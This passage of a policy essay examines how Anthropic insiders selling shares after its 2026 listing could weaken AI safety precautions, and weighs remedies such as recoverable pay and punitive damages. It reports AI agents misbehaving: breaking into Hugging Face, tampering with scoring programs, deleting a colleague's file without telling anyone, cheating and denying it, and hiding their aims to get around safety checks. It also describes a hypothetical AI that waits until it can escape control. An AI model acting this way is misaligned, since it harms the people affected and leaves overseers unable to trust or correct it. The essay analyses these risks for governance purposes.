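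Better security keeps dangerous models away from people who would use them carelessly, and makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company's control. It therefore guards against two of the ways AI might cause extinction.

### Disclosure of incidents

Hiding an incident is a clear example of short-termism, because the secret has to last only until the insider has sold. If Anthropic's staff had sold all 315 million shares they were allowed to sell on the first day at $83, while hiding something that would have cut the price by 10%, buyers would have overpaid by about $2.6 billion. Nothing suggests that they did this. Securities law forbids it, but prosecutors can act only once they learn what was hidden.

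OpenAI could hardly have hidden its models' break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim was another company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on six days of work at OpenAI to find out how the models had behaved. A company could more easily hide an incident that stayed inside it, because there would be no outside victim to complain.

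In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading AI company admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, who would report incidents and check that the company kept its safety promises. Anthropic has since begun working with some. If the evaluators owned no shares in the company and could publish quickly, insiders would find it much harder to sell their own shares before bad news came out. Disclosure also lowers the risk of extinction if other developers learn from it. Amodei urged all developers to act as if the break-in had happened to them.

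### Monitoring of AI agents inside the company

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and AI companies increasingly use them for their own research. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that misaligned models could undermine its safety research or introduce flaws into the training of future models. Such a flaw might not show for years, and without good monitoring nobody would know where it came from.

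Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and never reported it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If real work resembled the tests and a company's agents did 100,000 tasks a day, 800 of them would involve cheating even at the lowest rate.

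A supervisor cannot rely on asking the agents what they did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of the model's actions before restoring access to a limited group. Later in the year it extended its monitoring to training runs. Companies have an ordinary business reason to do some of this, because an agent that deletes a colleague's files costs the company money immediately. Selling shares early is more of a problem for subtler failures that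 cost the company nothing until much later.

### Research on aligning future systems

If a company neglects research on controlling AI systems it has not yet built, the neglect may cause no problems or customer complaints until it builds them. If those systems are ten years away, every current employee can sell their shares before then.

They may be much closer. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Six months from then is March 2027, about two months before Anthropic's founders can sell any more of their shares. If AI advances faster, shareholders will have less time to sell before the harm occurs.

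This research addresses extinction more directly than the other precautions, but an insider's shares may still influence which research she prefers. A team could spend a year making today's agents follow instructions better, or working out how to check a system smarter than anyone on the team. Better agents would raise next year's sales, while the other project might not earn anything until after most of the team had sold their shares.

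### Promises to slow or pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safeguards to what its models could do. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to protect it more strictly, and would pause development if it could not do so in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and turned several other requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

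In its announcement, Anthropic said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this did not prove they were dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic added that politicians had turned against regulation and that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Williams and Freund also describe the argument that less responsible companies might take the lead if Anthropic stopped while its rivals continued. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger an expensive pause.

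Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers still thought the company had broken its word. Both accounts can be right. Williams and Freund found the escape clause in a footnote and say Anthropic failed to correct people who took the promise as binding. They still prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not have kept.

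Anyone can see when a company drops such a promise, but investors may not mind. Nine months later they bought Anthropic's shares in the largest IPO on record. A pause would probably lower the share price at once, whereas any harm from going too fast might come after the staff had sold. Staff who plan to sell early therefore have a strong financial reason to oppose a pause.

A pause does most to prevent extinction if rivals pause too and researchers use the time well. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and asks for slower progress instead.

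### How exposed each decision is

The table assumes that insiders begin to sell at a listing and finish about a year later.

| Decision | When a failure would show | Who would notice | Could insiders sell first? | Does the precaution also lower extinction risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Usually weeks, but years for rare faults | Customers and outside researchers | Only for rare faults | Yes, if the tests look for dangerous abilities |
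| Protection of users | Months to years | Users, families and courts | Often | Very little |
| Security of weights | Hours if the thief publishes them, otherwise years or never | Security staff or intelligence agencies | Usually | Yes |
| Disclosure of incidents | When a victim complains or someone leaks | Victims, staff and embedded evaluators | Yes, if the secret lasts | Yes, if others act on the news |
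| Monitoring of agents | Days for crude failures, years for subtle ones | Staff, if the monitoring works | Yes, for subtle failures | Yes |
| Research on future systems | When those systems exist | Perhaps nobody in time | Yes, unless progress is very fast | Yes, most directly |
| Promises to pause | At once for a dropped promise, later for the harm | The public | Yes, before the harm | Yes, especially if rivals slow down too |

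Early selling matters most for failures that can stay hidden, such as stolen weights, secret incidents and subtle sabotage by agents. Precautions against these failures also help prevent extinction, so an insider who wants to live has some reason to support them whatever equity she holds, but that reason may be too weak.

### Pressure that would remain if nobody held shares

AI companies would still have rivals, customers and bills if they replaced all their employees' equity with cash. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the people who described OpenAI's shorter tests blamed the need to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed its changed position on pausing to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

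Such explanations are only weak evidence about motives, because an executive who was thinking of her own shares would be unlikely to say so. The companies' finances are better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that before the listing Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Even with the proceeds of the listing, it would have little more than a quarter of the money it had committed to spend. A company with such commitments must keep its revenue growing, whoever owns it. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

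Personal equity and commercial pressure should affect the timing of safety decisions differently. Anthropic's next lock-up release is on December 15. A holder who sells that day would much prefer that the company announce an incident on December 16 rather than December 14, though the company itself generally gains little from such a delay. If AI companies repeatedly disclosed incidents just after insiders could sell, that would point to personal equity. Rushed testing in the month when a rival releases a new model would point to competition. Nobody has enough cases to run this test yet, because there is only one listing and it is only weeks old.

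Equity can make employees more short-sighted than their company. A company that expects to sell AI for decades has a commercial reason to guard its reputation, even if half of its staff plan to cash out their equity and leave next year. But if the company expects to win or lose a race within two years, commercial pressure may make it just as short-sighted as any employee.

A company's legal form may give its directors some room to resist short-term pressure. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it is a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This warns investors that its decisions may not favour short-term results, so shareholders who lost money because the company delayed a model would find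 it hard to claim they had not been told.

However, the duty does not require any particular delay, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Amodei says the company has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and he expects it to accept embedded evaluators but not to slow down alone.

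### Whether precautions against scandal also prevent extinction

Selling early weakens an insider's reason to prevent a scandal, but not her reason to prevent extinction. If precautions against scandal also make extinction less likely, when she plans to sell affects both risks. For instance, suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and a tenth of that risk comes from the same faults that make AI agents cheat today. A company that halved those faults to please its customers would cut the total risk to 9.5%, but insiders who planned to sell before the customers complained would have less financial reason to pay for the work.

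Some evidence suggests that cheating and more serious misbehaviour are connected. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's researchers found that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the same connection. A developer who stops models from cheating because it annoys customers may therefore also prevent much worse misbehaviour.

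Tools and habits can carry over too. Anthropic says its original policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material such as help with biological weapons. Other companies have since built similar ones. OpenAI developed its new tests and monitoring in response to failures it caught during limited use. Staff who have stopped a release over a minor fault may find it easier to stop one over a deadly fault, because they know whom to call and expect managers to listen.

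But customers and courts can punish only what they can see. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil describes an AI system that understands its situation and serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Until then, nobody would have a reason to complain or sue. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment.

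Training against visible faults could make this worse. A model might cheat on 100 of 1,000 tasks before a round of training, and be caught only five times afterwards. It may now cheat on five tasks, or it may still cheat on 100 and hide 95 of them. Its score on a test like Gray Swan's would be the same in both cases, and so would its customers' satisfaction, at least until the hidden cheating caused trouble. To tell the two apart, researchers would need tests that the model did not recognise as tests, or a way to examine its internal workings.

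The answer probably depends on the precaution. Guarding the weights and recording what agents do can help whatever a model's motives are, as long as the model cannot evade these measures. Training a model to behave well helps only if the good behaviour is sincere. Anthropic's finding about cheating is evidence for carry-over, but it comes from models that researchers were able to catch, and the models that matter most for extinction may be ones they cannot catch.

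### Longer lock-ups and recoverable pay

Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual before its listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. A five-year lock-up would keep insiders exposed to most product faults, lawsuits and hidden incidents, but it would extend their horizon only for firm-level disasters.

A lock-up, which stops an insider from selling her shares, makes her care about later scandals. It can also make a gamble more attractive, because it keeps nearly all her wealth dependent on the company's success. The insider with the $44 million stake would accept a far smaller risk of death once she had sold half of it.

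Recoverable pay avoids part of this problem. The insider could sell when she liked, but she would have to return some of the money if a serious safety failure came to light within five years. If she sold for $44 million and the failure cut the share price by 60%, she would return $26.4 million, the same amount she would have lost by keeping the shares. If a reckless release doubled the price, she would gain nothing, whereas she would have made another $44 million by keeping the shares. So after selling, she would still have a reason to prevent failures but no reason to take risks.

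American stock exchanges already require listed companies to recover some executive bonuses when the accounts behind them turn out to be wrong. A similar rule for AI would have to define a safety failure, which is harder than defining an accounting error, and decide which employees had enough influence to be responsible. A junior engineer should not lose her house because an executive ignored her warning. Companies would also struggle to collect from people who had spent the money or given it away. The rule would not recover any money after a theft of model weights that stayed secret for six years.

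### Punitive damages for near misses

Neither remedy solves the judgment-proof problem, which is that a company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes that when a smaller accident shows that a company has been risking such a catastrophe, courts should make it pay punitive damages for that risk, in addition to compensating the victim.

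In a simple version of the idea, the charge for each near miss is

punitive damages = chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe ÷ chance of near miss

If a release has a 0.01% chance of causing $15 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1.5 billion. If it also has a 1% chance of a near miss that costs $100 million, the punitive damages for the near miss would be $150 billion. Before the release, the company's expected punitive damages would be $1.5 billion (1% of $150 billion), equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

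A $500 million precaution that halves both risks would save a company worth $1.5 trillion only about $76 million under ordinary strict liability, because the company could never pay for most of the catastrophe. With the punitive damages, the precaution would save it more than $750 million and so be worth its cost.

Near misses may also come years before the catastrophe they resemble, when more of the people who made the decision still hold shares. Anyone who sold before the near miss would escape the charge, so the proposal would work better alongside recoverable pay or a longer lock-up.

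Weil's plan would also make developers strictly liable for harm and require them to carry more insurance as their models gained dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he explains that current American law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. The punitive damages in the example are 1,500 times the ordinary damages, so judges might strike them down even if a legislature allowed them.

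The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it would be to calculate damages. By Amodei's account, it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but a more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. A court would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was when OpenAI ran the agents. In the example, lowering the estimate from 0.01% to 0.001% would cut the damages from $150 billion to $15 billion, and experts on AI risk disagree by more than a factor of ten.

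Another objection is that companies might learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. They could train their models to avoid the kinds of accident that end in court, for example, without fixing the underlying fault. Weil acknowledges this danger. He would base the damages heavily on how much the risk of catastrophe falls when the risk of a given kind of accident falls, which economists call an elasticity. An accident would carry the full charge if halving its chance also halves the chance of catastrophe, and no extra charge if the chance of catastrophe stays the same. In the second case, the company would gain nothing extra by preventing the accident for show. Courts would then have to decide, case by case, whether precautions against small accidents also reduce the risk of large ones, which researchers cannot yet determine.

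The proposal also depends on near misses because, as Weil says, liability can deter large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones accompany them. It would do little to reduce the risk from an AI system that serves its users faithfully until it can escape, and he is unsure whether any politically realistic policy would do much about that kind of risk.

At $10 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people would count as $80 quadrillion of harm. A 0.01% chance of extinction is therefore an expected loss of $8 trillion, more than five times the value of the company in the example. The company would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages, even for a near miss that gave warning of the catastrophe.

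Liability also can't do much about races between companies. Weil concedes in an essay for LawAI that if one company's progress leads its rivals to hurry, a court could not fairly hold that company liable for the rivals' accidents. Liability therefore doesn't address much of the commercial pressure that leads companies to shorten tests and abandon promises to pause.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a way to fill the gap until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. With liability, regulators also don't need to know the right precautions in advance, which is an advantage while engineers still disagree about them.

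Regulation can still influence decisions that liability cannot. Amodei's outline for a law, published in November 2026, would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself. These rules would apply before any accident, and equally whether a company's employees had sold all their shares or kept them.
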